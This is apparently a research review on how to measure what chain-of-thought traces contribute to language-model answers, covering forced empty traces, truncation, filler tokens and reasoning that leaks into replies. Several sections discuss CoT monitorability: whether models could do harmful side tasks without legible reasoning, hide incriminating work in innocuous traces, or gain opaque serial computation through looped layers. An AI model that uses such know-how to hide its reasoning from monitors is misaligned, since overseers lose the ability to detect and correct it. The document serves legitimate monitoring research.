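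Their fake completion is the single sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) contains longer texts that could serve the same purpose. The writer promises to go step by step, claims to remember the method from class, double-checks, and declares the answer found without stating it. These texts are closer to real traces in length and tone, but they also include the false claim that the model already knows the answer, which might encourage it to guess.

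The strictest method is to prefill the start of the answer with "Answer:" or a similar phrase. If the answer is a single letter, the model has to produce it in one forward pass, as in the last step of the 2023 experiments. With a closed model, a researcher can put "Answer:" at the end of the question instead, but the model may reason anyway.

### What NoThinking removes

Ma and colleagues tested their method, NoThinking, mainly on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model trained on reasoning traces generated by the larger DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were competition mathematics, programming (LiveCodeBench) and proving theorems in a formal language that a computer can check (MiniF2F and ProofNet).

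On the theorems, NoThinking did about as well as normal reasoning with 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On the other tasks it did worse on a single attempt, but it caught up when the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts was correct. They call this measure pass@$k$. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a problem are correct, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

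averaged over problems. The largest $k$ was 64 for the smaller collections. A model that is right on 10% of independent attempts has a 99.9% chance of at least one success in 64, and so does one that is right on 60%, to within a rounding error. The curves can therefore meet at high $k$ even if the trace makes a large difference to ordinary accuracy.

Ma and colleagues also compared the methods with equal token budgets. On AMC 2023, a high-school mathematics competition, with 700 tokens, NoThinking solved 51.3% of problems and normal reasoning solved 28.9%. When a model reached its limit, the software closed any open reasoning block and inserted "Final Answer:", so many of the normal traces were probably cut off at 700 tokens. The result is useful to someone with a fixed budget, but it doesn't show that complete traces contribute little. With about 3,500 tokens, normal reasoning solved more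 problems on single attempts.

More importantly, NoThinking doesn't measure no-CoT accuracy, because the model still writes out a solution step by step after the closing tag before answering. The method removes the long exploratory reasoning, with its false starts and checks, but leaves a shorter chain of thought in the visible reply. A formal proof is also a written sequence of steps, which may be one reason the theorem results held up so well, although Ma and colleagues leave that question open. On LiveCodeBench, closing the block hardly reduced the number of tokens.

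The study also included Qwen-32B-Instruct, a model with the same architecture but no training in long reasoning. NoThinking did much better than this model on LiveCodeBench and on the AIME, a harder mathematics competition, so training on long traces had also improved the reasoning model's short solutions. Anyone who used Qwen-32B-Instruct as the "without reasoning" arm would have credited that improvement to the trace.

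### How strange is an empty block?

In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) wanted to use reinforcement learning to teach two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, to reason only on hard problems. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat its own responses that earn a high reward. But the probability that either model would start its reasoning block with the closing tag was close to zero, so there were no direct answers to reward. Forcing an empty trace therefore puts these models in a position they would almost never reach by themselves.

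Zhang and colleagues solved the problem by choosing the first token for the model during training. Half of the responses began with the closing tag and half with a common opening word such as "Alright". Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and skipping the reasoning earned a bonus of 0.05, so skipping raised the expected reward whenever it lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points. Training on 40,000 mathematics problems made the empty trace on-policy for easy problems. The trained 7-billion-parameter model skipped its reasoning on 99.6% of problems in GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 76.6% in MATH-500 and 6.3% in AIME 2024.

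The GSM8K scores give a rough idea of how much familiarity matters. Before training, the larger model scored 87.9% with its own traces and 85.1% with a forced empty one. After training, it scored 91.0% with almost no traces, which was better than it had done with reasoning before training. An experimenter who saw only the first two scores might have concluded that reasoning was worth three points on these problems.

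Familiarity explains only part of the six-point rise from 85.1% to 91.0%, because the training also gave the model practice at mathematics. Zhang and colleagues trained other copies on the same problems with methods that shortened the traces but never skipped them, and the best of these scored 88.9%. This suggests that practice doesn't explain the whole rise either, though those methods aimed mainly at brevity. Some reasoning may also have moved into the visible solutions. When the trained model skipped its trace, 4.2% of its solutions contained words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", compared with 0.9% for the original model with a forced empty trace.

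The results for MMLU, the collection of exam questions also used in 2023, give more direct evidence of disruption. With a forced empty trace, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 20.6%, down from 35.7% with reasoning. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Losing its reasoning should not make a model worse than random guessing, so at least four of the fifteen lost points probably have another cause, such as replies that never named an option. A score below chance is worth looking for in any ablation because it is one of the few results that can show a positive $S$ without a second control.

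Van Deventer and colleagues measured how predictable the start of a trace is. Without special instructions, Qwen3-32B gave "Okay" a 99.89% probability of being the first word, and OLMo-3.1-32B gave it 99.52%. "Alright" took nearly all of the rest, leaving less than 0.01% for every other opening. Asking for a different style barely changed this, though it made first words suited to that style somewhat more likely. The sentence used in NoThinking also begins with "Okay", so for models like these it is probably a less unusual start than an immediate closing tag, though the closing tag one sentence later is still unusual.

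The researchers then prefilled the start of the trace with 1 to 64 tokens from an example that obeyed the constraint, and let the model continue. Even one token substantially raised compliance in the rest of the trace. In a separate test, they only forbade "Okay" and "Alright" as the first word. Average compliance rose from 0.078 to 0.254 in Qwen3-32B and from 0.029 to 0.225 in OLMo-3.1-32B. Prefilling helped a lot with many constraints that required adding markers or changing style, but hardly at all with those that required leaving out a given word.

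These experiments measured whether models followed instructions about form, so they do not show that one prefilled token changes accuracy. But if a single token can change the style of a whole trace, two fake completions with the same meaning might also lead to different answers. Researchers can try several wordings and report how far the scores differ before attributing a drop to missing reasoning. Comparing the prefill with a trained non-thinking mode, where both exist, also helps. *Trust, but Don't Verify* based its analysis of the models' internal processing on prefilled answers, then checked the behaviour with the reasoning switch on and off. The main pattern appeared in both modes in all four models, so the prefill is unlikely to have produced it.

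### Reasoning that moves elsewhere

A model without a reasoning block can often reason in its reply. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, gave four open models a forced empty trace on MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). These are the averages over the five collections:

| Model | Accuracy, own trace | Accuracy, empty trace | Reply length, own trace (tokens) | Reply length, empty trace (tokens) | Replies with a second closing tag, empty trace |
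|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 51.7% | 33.1% | 769 | 2,138 | 3.4% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 76.9% | 57.7% | 547 | 1,004 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.5% | 67.2% | 822 | 2,903 | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.1% | 79.7% | 636 | 4,794 | 60.3% |

QwQ-32B's drop of only 3.4 points shows mainly that the control failed to remove its reasoning. With reasoning on, the model wrote 4,868 tokens of trace and 636 of reply, and with an empty trace it still wrote 4,794 tokens, or 87% of that total. In 60.3% of cases it later produced another closing tag, as if the reasoning had only then ended. The other three models rarely or never repeated the tag, but their replies still grew to between two and four times the usual length. The prompt in all arms also asked the model to "reason step by step", so the models were following instructions when they reasoned in their replies.

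Koh and colleagues mainly studied closing tags inserted in the middle of a trace, which engineers use to save tokens once a model seems to have settled on an answer. They used two methods to decide when to insert the tag. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer whenever it writes "Wait", and stops the reasoning if the model gives that answer a probability above 95%. DynaSoR prompts for an answer every 256 tokens and stops the reasoning when three in a row agree. Each method then inserts the closing tag and lets the model write its reply.

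Averaged over the collections, QwQ-32B wrote a second closing tag in 33.9% of replies under DEER and 22.8% under DynaSoR. The figures for R1-Distill-14B were 16.3% and 28.4%, while R1-Distill-1.5B and Qwen3-14B stayed below 3%. Replies never contained a second closing tag when the model had closed the block itself. For R1-Distill-14B on MATH-500, second closing tags were uncommon when DEER removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, but appeared in about 40% of replies when it removed more than nine tenths.

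The text before the second tag looks like the missing reasoning. Its length correlated with the number of reasoning tokens saved by the early stop (0.67), while the length of the text after the second tag correlated with the length of an ordinary reply (0.71). On the AIME problems where R1-Distill-14B repeated the tag under DEER, the median reply had 4,674 tokens and 22 uses of "Wait" before the second tag, and 463 tokens and no "Wait" after it. Koh and colleagues call this spurious termination.

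The resumed reasoning also helped the model answer correctly. When the researchers increased the model's attention to the inserted tag, far fewer replies resumed the reasoning. On problems where R1-Distill-14B had originally resumed reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8% on MATH-500 and from 84.1% to 68.2% on GSM8K. On the remaining problems, accuracy rose slightly. An experiment that ignores resumed reasoning will therefore underestimate what the trace contributes.

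Checking for a second tag is an easy way to catch this kind of leakage, but preventing the model from writing the tag doesn't stop the leakage. When Koh and colleagues did that to R1-Distill-14B, its average reply grew from 1,252 to 2,189 tokens and its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 69.4%. Adding a phrase that announces the answer just before the inserted tag worked much better. Second tags almost disappeared (0.1%), the average reply shrank to 444 tokens, and accuracy was 74.6%. This result favours a fake completion over a bare empty block, though these models had real, partly finished traces in their context.

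Checking for a repeated tag doesn't catch ordinary working in the reply. Qwen3-14B wrote almost 3,000 tokens with an empty trace and never repeated the tag. Searching for words such as "Wait" also misses plain calculations. In the AdaptThink tests, the 7-billion-parameter model's replies to GSM8K problems averaged 283 tokens with a forced empty trace, which is enough to work out a grade-school problem. The most dependable check is a hard limit on tokens before the answer. In their trial answers, Koh and colleagues allowed 2 tokens for multiple-choice questions and up to 30 for MATH-500, where an answer may be a long formula. The limit works best with a prefilled "Answer:", because otherwise a model that starts on a full solution and runs out of tokens will be marked wrong on problems it could have answered.

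An agent may also work through a problem in its tool calls, for example in code comments, a search query or a file that it reads again later. Limiting its visible reply does not restrict this reasoning, so experimenters have to inspect or limit the tool calls as well.

Researchers also have to decide how to score samples where the model reasons despite the no-CoT condition. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiled evidence on no-CoT ability across many models. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of that post, the analysis excluded any Claude model that reasoned on more than 10% of samples and, for the rest, marked each sample with reasoning as wrong. This prevents reasoning from inflating the score, but it can understate a model's ability by up to ten percentage points. Dropping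 those samples instead would make the test too easy if models reason mostly on hard problems. Reporting the score under both rules shows how much the choice affects it.

### Which mistake matters more

Leakage makes a trace look less useful than it is. A control that confuses the model, or asks it to answer in a way it was not trained to, makes the trace look more necessary than it is. For someone deciding whether reasoning tokens are worth their price, either mistake only wastes some money. Overestimating the need for the trace is much more serious if a developer claims that a model cannot do some harmful task without writing out its reasoning, and that a monitor reading the traces would therefore catch it.

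The claim that a model needs its trace is about the best accuracy it can reach without CoT, however it is asked. Provided no reasoning leaks into the output, the score from any one method is only a lower bound on that accuracy. Suppose a model scores 20% with an empty trace, 35% with a fake completion and 50% when the prompt includes worked examples of direct answers. The model can then do at least half of the task without written reasoning, but a developer who tried only the empty trace would conclude that it could do a fifth. A single high score is enough to refute the claim, whereas low scores, however many, might only mean that nobody has found the right prompt.

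A serious attempt to establish such a claim therefore includes many methods, such as adding filler to the prompt and briefly training the model on direct answers. The highest of many noisy scores will be a little too high by luck, so it is better to choose the method on one set of problems and measure its accuracy on another.

An argument in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) depends on the limits of no-CoT ability. As quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, the card reports that Astra could solve mathematical side tasks during other work, but that a monitor looking for them always noticed. The card suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to misaligned tasks that need no chain of thought. The post objects that a trace can help with a forbidden task without giving it away, just as a revolutionary can write down train times in a notebook that the secret police will read.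 The objection seems right when the incriminating part of the task takes little thought, but when that part requires long reasoning, no-CoT ability is still a meaningful limit, provided the measurement did not underestimate it.

### No-CoT ability in late 2026

In December, the UK AI Security Institute estimated this limit at 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and at most 6 minutes for earlier models. As 凤凰网科技 notes, these times measure how hard the problems are for a strong student, not how long the model takes. The institute's estimate at Astra's release in September was about 30 minutes. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* says that the model's general ability would have suggested only 5 to 9 minutes.

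The institute warned that it had little time for testing and that contamination might have inflated the September estimate, because Astra might have seen the problems or similar ones in training. A model can recall an answer without reasoning, so contamination raises no-CoT accuracy in the same misleading way as leakage. Outside researchers cannot easily check the figure because the setting without reasoning is not public. If they write their own prompt, they will probably get a lower number and won't know whether contamination or the prompt explains the difference.

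Barlark's summary of draganover's post gives a second estimate, for an unnamed internal model at OpenAI, of 25 minutes, with a range from 15 to 50. The range includes both of the institute's figures for Astra. Even the low end is well above what the institute found in earlier models, although differences between the two sets of problems may account for some of the gap.

draganover argues that most of this growth follows from better prediction of text. The usual measure of prediction is perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next, and draganover finds that it correlates strongly with later no-CoT ability. OpenAI reached a similar result, and expects that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The institute's own report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence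 & Trends in AI Monitorability*, says that monitorability has in some respects weakened faster than expected.

Whether perplexity explains Astra is disputed. Tomek Korbak, who worked on monitoring at OpenAI, attributed Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence and ruled out architectural changes as the cause. In OpenAI's data, Astra lies on the trend. But according to Barlark, OpenAI included Astra when fitting that trend, and when draganover fitted the line to earlier models only, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark. A gap that large suggests something besides perplexity contributed. It could be the architecture, but contamination or a change in the training data would produce the same gap.

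### Models that reuse their layers

Recurrent depth, the reuse of layers within one forward pass, may confound ablations because it changes how much serial computation a model can still do after the reasoning trace is removed. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI uses recurrent depth in part of Astra.

Suppose that a model has $a$ layers that run once per token and $b$ layers that run $R$ times. The longest sequence of dependent steps in one forward pass, counted in layers, is

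$$d = a + bR.$$

With a trace of $n$ tokens and an answer of $m$ tokens, the model can carry out at most about $(n+m)d$ sequential steps. An empty trace removes $nd$ of these and leaves $md$. For a model with 64 layers and a one-token answer, 64 steps remain if each layer runs once. If 32 of the layers run three times and the rest run once, 32 + 96 = 128 steps remain, but the written text is identical in both cases.

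The extra steps can matter a good deal. In the experiments with strings of rotations, doubling the layers from four to eight let small transformers without a chain of thought follow strings more than three times as long. Those models had separate layers and no loops, but *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that effective depth matters much more than how a model achieves it. On this view, a 32-layer model that runs twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once, and may be slightly easier, because repeating the same weights restricts what it can compute. If Astra's depth is also within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as OpenAI has assured, then the effect of the extra steps would be fairly tightly limited.

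One complication is that the number of loops can change. In a comment on the same post, the writer points to a looped model that rarely used 64 loops in training but used them effectively afterwards. If a developer raises the number of loops after an evaluation, no-CoT ability may rise too, even with identical or nearly identical weights. A measurement therefore applies only to the number of loops used in the test.

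The other concerns the cache of earlier computations. In an ordinary transformer, the top layer's output reaches later positions only as written tokens. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* warns that counting loops per token may not be enough. If the loops share a cache, an early loop at one position might read the result of a late loop at a previous position. Sequential computation could then build up across the prompt without any written reasoning, and the limit $md$ would no longer hold.

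Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a definition from Google DeepMind to propose a standard way to calculate how much serial computation a model can do without putting it into words. Redwood wants AI companies to share such information about their architectures. A researcher comparing two generations of models could then tell whether both can still do about the same amount of serial computation when the trace is empty. Otherwise, a smaller drop in the newer model's performance might reflect either better use of each layer or more passes through the layers.

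## Cutting the reasoning short: truncation and early answers

Researchers can also remove only the end of the trace. They let the model write a complete trace, cut it at a series of points, make the model answer after each cut, and plot the results against the share of the trace kept. The plot can show accuracy or agreement, which is how often the model gives the same answer as it does after the complete trace. Agreement is useful for testing whether an answer depends on its trace, and it doesn't require an answer key. Accuracy is better for measuring how much the extra text improves the model's answers.

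### The 2023 results

Lanham and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence, starting with no sentences, and measured how often the model's answer matched the one it gave after the full trace. If the answer stopped changing well before the end, they called the reasoning post-hoc.

They summarised each task's curves by the area over the curve (AOC). Let $a_n(f)$ be the agreement for traces of $n$ sentences when the model sees a fraction $f$ of them, and let $w_n$ be the share of traces with that length. Then

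$$\text{AOC} = \sum_n w_n \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - a_n(f)\bigr)\,df.$$

An AOC of zero means that cutting the trace never changed the answer. Suppose four-sentence traces are cut after zero, one, two, three and four sentences, and the answers match the full-trace answer 40%, 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time. If straight lines join these points, the AOC is 0.35. A curve that stays at 60% from the start through the third sentence and rises to 100% with the fourth also has an AOC of 0.35. The AOC can therefore be the same whether agreement rises steadily or jumps at the end.

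| Task | AOC | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the answer in more than 60% of cases on AQuA, but in fewer than 10% on OpenBookQA and the two ARC collections. The AOC predicted the gain in accuracy poorly. LogiQA had the second-highest AOC, but reasoning raised accuracy on it by only about one point. Reasoning lowered accuracy on HellaSwag by almost five points, yet HellaSwag had a higher AOC than four tasks where reasoning raised accuracy.

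Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. To save computing time, they used only the cut at zero, which compares answers with and without a trace. On seven of the eight tasks, removing the trace changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the one with 175 billion. Even smaller models gained little or nothing from reasoning, perhaps because they could not yet use it. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, answers changed less often in larger models and on easier problems, as one would expect if a trace matters less to a model that can already solve the problem.

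### What the test gets right, and the forced jump

Truncation resembles a dose-response trial, with the amount of reasoning as the dose. In a drug trial of this kind, researchers give each group a different dose. If patients improve more with each increase, the drug is a more plausible cause than anything all the groups share.

The main advantage of this test is that every prefix is the model's own text, written for the problem at hand, so $S$ should be close to zero up to the cut. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) chose truncation because the result of editing a trace depends on how the model interprets the edit.

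To truncate the reasoning, the experimenter closes the reasoning block, perhaps in the middle of a calculation, and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". This creates an unnatural situation, because a model rarely ends its own reasoning this way. The model may resume its reasoning in the reply, as Koh and colleagues found, unless the experimenter allows only a token or two.

The position of the cut can make the jump more or less abrupt. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) cuts traces at every 10% of their tokens, which can leave a sentence unfinished. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) splits them at paragraph breaks. Cuts could also fall at headings and bullet points. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) treats these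 as separate units when blocking a model's access to parts of its trace, because models often format their reasoning this way.

There is some evidence that the jump matters. Ballon and colleagues asked for a single letter and recorded the total probability the model gave to anything else. In the Qwen3 models, this probability was higher after early cuts, so the model was less likely to answer with a letter. Boppana and colleagues compared forced answers with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the model's final answer from its internal activations. In smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe became more accurate as the trace went on, while the forced answers did not. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the off-policy prompt may explain why forced answers do worse in smaller models. That is possible, but a probe can also pick up information that the model would not use,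 so the gap between the probe and the forced answers doesn't measure $S$.

A simple check is to force an answer after the complete trace and compare it with the answer the model gave on its own. The two agreed in at least 98.3% of cases in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026). Ballon and colleagues, however, found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell substantially between 90% and 100% of the trace. In 27% of its traces, the model had written the formatting command that puts a box around an answer, which biased the forced answer towards "A". A method of forcing answers must pass this check, but passing is little evidence that the method works in the middle of a trace, where the model would not naturally stop.

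Carlon and colleagues also compare finished and truncated traces more directly, using the low, medium and high reasoning effort settings of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. For each problem, they cut the high-effort trace to the length at which the low- or medium-effort trace had ended. Across eight comparisons, forced answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate after the finished traces than after the truncated ones. With a fixed cut at 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from problems where only the lower-effort trace had finished. When neither trace had finished, the differences were small and went in both directions.

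The first part of a long trace is therefore a poor substitute for a complete short trace. A developer who wants to know how accurate a model would be with half as much reasoning should set it to reason briefly instead of cutting its usual traces in half.

### When some reasoning is worse than none

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, found a larger effect. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on mathematics under five conditions: ordinary chain of thought, reasoning only in code, reasoning only in comments, reasoning in both code and comments, and a direct answer. They measured how many tokens each model normally used in each condition, then limited it to 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number on AIME problems.

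At half its usual budget, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems with a chain of thought and 53% without one. At 30% of its budget, it solved 7% with a chain of thought and 47% without. Gemini solved 17% with a tenth of its usual chain of thought and 67% with a direct answer. But Grok still solved 83% at a tenth of its budget and 97% at 70%. The format of the reasoning also mattered. At half budget, Gemini solved none of the problems when reasoning in comments and 47% when reasoning in code.

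Su and colleagues suggest that a broken chain leaves the model in an inconsistent state and misleads it. Their experiment can't establish this, because they capped the length of new traces instead of cutting finished ones and forcing an answer. They don't describe a separate step for getting an answer from a model that reaches its limit, so some of the low scores may come from replies that ended before giving any answer.

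The direct-answer scores are also hard to interpret. Gemini still scored 67% with a tenth of the tokens it normally used in that condition, which would be surprising if it normally wrote only the answer. Prompts enforced the condition, so models may still have written some reasoning. The samples look small too. The reported percentages all fit a set of 30 problems, in which case 17% and 53% are 5 and 16 correct answers.

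Studies that cut finished traces generally find that accuracy rises with the amount kept. Carlon and colleagues, for example, report that Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question) without reasoning, 60.0% when stopped at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192, almost the 76.8% it scored with complete traces. So a partial trace is not usually worse than none in this kind of test, though it could be for some models and tasks.

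If it is, the curve no longer shows a simple response to dose. Let $A(f)$ be the measured accuracy after keeping a fraction $f$, and $A_0(f)$ the accuracy the model would have with the same information but without the unnatural stop. The disruption is $S(f) = A_0(f) - A(f)$, and the rise between an early cut $f$ and a later cut $g$ is

$$A(g) - A(f) = \bigl[A_0(g) - A_0(f)\bigr] + \bigl[S(f) - S(g)\bigr].$$

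When accuracy rises as the model sees more of its reasoning trace, the rise may reflect less disruption as well as the value of the added reasoning. Suppose a model scores 50% with no trace, 20% with half of it and 80% with all of it. Someone who saw only the last two scores might credit the second half with 60 points, though the full trace raises accuracy by only 30 points over answering directly. Agreement curves have the same problem, because a disruptive cutoff changes answers and so raises the area over the curve (AOC).

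A dip can also be genuine. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b often held one or more provisional answers with high confidence before reaching its final one. If the reasoning is cut off while the model is pursuing a wrong idea, it may give a wrong answer to a problem it would have guessed correctly at the start. In that case $A_0(f)$ itself is lower in the middle, and a gentler way of stopping would not remove the dip.

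### Matched and paired cuts

Even a rising curve might not reflect the content of the reasoning, since longer prefixes also give the model more positions to compute over and more text that looks like reasoning. So Ballon and colleagues ran three controls at every cut, each with as many tokens as the real prefix: random tokens, part of a trace from another question, and the real prefix with its tokens shuffled. They tested five open models on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

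| Text before the forced answer | Change in accuracy from no trace (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Model's own complete trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Own tokens, shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |

Neither length alone nor the general form of a trace explains much of the gain. The shuffled tokens help somewhat, perhaps because important numbers and terms survive the shuffling. Every arm ends with the same forced stop, so comparing arms at the same cut should remove some of the stop's effect, but it can't remove all of it because interrupting a calculation is different from interrupting a string of random tokens. The controls are also disruptive themselves. Another question's trace can lower accuracy by up to 18 points, so subtracting the score with that trace from the score with the real trace would exaggerate what the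 reasoning contributes.

Comparing different cuts in the same trace avoids introducing text from outside it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used a model's internal activations to estimate how much probability it gave to the correct answer at each step. They looked for steps where this estimate barely changed but conflicted with the text on whether the model had reached its answer. They suspected these steps were padding. For each problem, they cut the trace at one such step, at another step one or two places away, and at a random step, and forced an answer after each cut.

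Over 2,088 cases, cutting at the suspected padding gave accuracy 2.8 percentage points higher than cutting at a neighbouring step (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.7) and 7.8 points higher than cutting at random. The comparison is useful because the problem, the model and the abrupt stop are the same in each arm. But Li and colleagues chose the candidate step where the model's internal signal most favoured the correct answer. Stopping there unsurprisingly beats stopping at random, which may happen before the model has worked out the answer. The neighbouring cut is the more informative control, and the 2.8-point difference is the better estimate.

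That difference was about 8 points on two collections of logic and tracking puzzles, but close to zero on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. Li and colleagues infer that the later steps are padding when the answer comes early, but may still contain useful computation on harder problems.

Cutting traces at a fixed number of tokens also requires accounting for those that have already finished, because the traces that remain tend to belong to harder problems. Only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's traces on GPQA-Diamond were still running at 8,192 tokens. Carlon and colleagues therefore let finished traces keep their natural answers and report how many are still running at each cut. When they looked only at unfinished traces, accuracy no longer rose steadily.

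### Reading a truncation curve

An average over many traces can rise gradually even if few of the individual traces do, because their jumps come at different places. Scalena and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence and tracked the model's confidence. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the largest increase from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The study included only traces where reasoning made a large difference to the model's confidence in the correct answer, so this pattern may not hold for every problem.

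An early plateau may occur because the model would have given the same answer without any reasoning, so it isn't evidence that the first few steps produced the answer and the rest were for show. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, found that Qwen3-4B's forced answer never changed on 58.6% of multiple-choice questions, 19.4% of mathematics problems and 97.7% of problems that required choosing a software tool. They report that answers changed on only 32% of problems overall, but this average depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

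Where a plateau begins also depends on how researchers treat brief changes of answer. Datta and colleagues counted 7.15 changes per mathematics problem for Qwen3-4B, but only 1.64 when they required a new answer to persist for several sentences.

Alternatively, the answer may already be in the text, where the model can copy it. To separate the two explanations, Boppana and colleagues gave each prefix to a second language model and asked whether the reasoning had reached an answer yet. On MMLU questions, DeepSeek-R1's forced answers were accurate long before the second model could identify an answer, so DeepSeek-R1 could probably answer many of the questions from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, both models began near chance and improved at similar rates. If the second model first becomes able to identify the answer just as a plateau begins, copying is a likely explanation.

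A plateau shows that the prefix is enough to produce the answer, but it doesn't prove that later text has no influence. Scalena and colleagues located the sentence with the largest jump, then altered half of the numbers in the text after it. The final answer stayed the same in 72% of runs, compared with 27% when they kept only the text up to the jump and altered half of its numbers. The early text mattered more, but altering the later text still changed more than a quarter of the answers.

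Conversely, a late jump in agreement doesn't prove that the last steps contributed most to the answer. On AQuA, agreement in the 2023 tests stayed low until the final two sentences, but those sentences usually contained the answer line, which the model could copy. In the problem about televisions, cutting the reasoning between "7.2%" and "choice (D)" would help distinguish calculation from copying. If the model already picks (D) at that point, the calculation was enough. If it picks (D) only when the letter is included, the jump may only reflect copying.

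Accuracy that rises gradually before the answer appears is better evidence that the steps contribute. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, two small Qwen models worked through grade-school problems and had to answer after each step. Of the problems they eventually solved, they answered fewer than 5% correctly after the first step, and accuracy rose over the later steps.

Ballon and colleagues found the steepest gains in the last 40% of the trace, which is also where the answer is most likely to be stated. Plotting accuracy against the distance from the answer's first appearance, instead of the share of the trace kept, would show how much of such a rise comes before the answer is stated. Li and colleagues locate that first appearance by searching the text for the correct answer. This is easy when the answer is an unusual number, but in a multiple-choice trace the correct letter may appear much earlier,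 when the model is only listing the options.

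## Replacing the reasoning with filler tokens

Cutting a trace short removes both content and tokens. To separate the two, researchers replace the reasoning with filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300. The model then has the same number of positions to compute over, but the text is unrelated to the problem. If filler itself has no effect, the difference in performance between the model's own trace and filler measures the value of the content. That assumption was reasonable for the models of 2022 and 2023, but many recent models do better with filler than without it.

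### What a model can compute over filler

Like any longer prompt, filler lets the model do more computation in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps. With $M$ filler tokens after a prompt of $K$ tokens, a model with $L$ layers computes $K+M$ vectors in each layer instead of $K$. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) point out in *Think before you speak* that when the model writes $M$ tokens of reasoning and reads them back in, the answer can depend on roughly $M \times L$ sequential steps. Letting the model write filler dots itself doesn't add these steps, because a token that could only have been a dot carries no result from one pass to the next.

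Extra width is still useful for some problems. The main example in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* is 3SUM. The input is a list of short strings of digits, and the question is whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For the list 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because 75, 22 and 13 add up to 00.

A transformer can check whether any three inputs sum to zero by using one dot for each pair of inputs. In one layer, each dot attends to its two inputs and stores their sum. In the next, each dot checks whether a third input cancels that sum. The final position then checks whether any dot has a match. The model can process all the dots in parallel because none depends on another's result. Without the dots, it has to fit the same comparisons into far fewer positions.

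*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers, given a number of filler tokens that grows polynomially with the input, can solve exactly the problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can take majority votes. On standard assumptions, multiplying out a long string of rotations is not in TC⁰, so a polynomial number of filler tokens would not let a fixed-depth model do the task that He and colleagues used.

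Running a transformer's layers in a loop adds the depth that filler lacks. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) finds that numerical precision and depth are the main limits on a transformer with filler, and that it can solve harder classes of problems if the number of loops grows with input length. A fixed number of loops deepens the model only by a constant factor. But these theorems are about inputs of unlimited length. A competition problem with five dependent steps may fit within the layers of a large model, and filler could then help with the parallel parts of each step.

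### Early results with dots and pauses

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) included a filler control in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They prompted the model to write only dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation that would solve the problem. On GSM8K, Google's LaMDA model with 137 billion parameters scored 6.5% when it answered directly, 6.4% with dots and 14.3% with a chain of thought. On a task that required tracking whether a coin was heads up after several people had or had not flipped it, the corresponding scores were 49.0%, 50.7% and 99.6%. Extra tokens alone didn't explain the benefit. But an equation for a grade-school problem is short, so the control tested only a small amount of filler.

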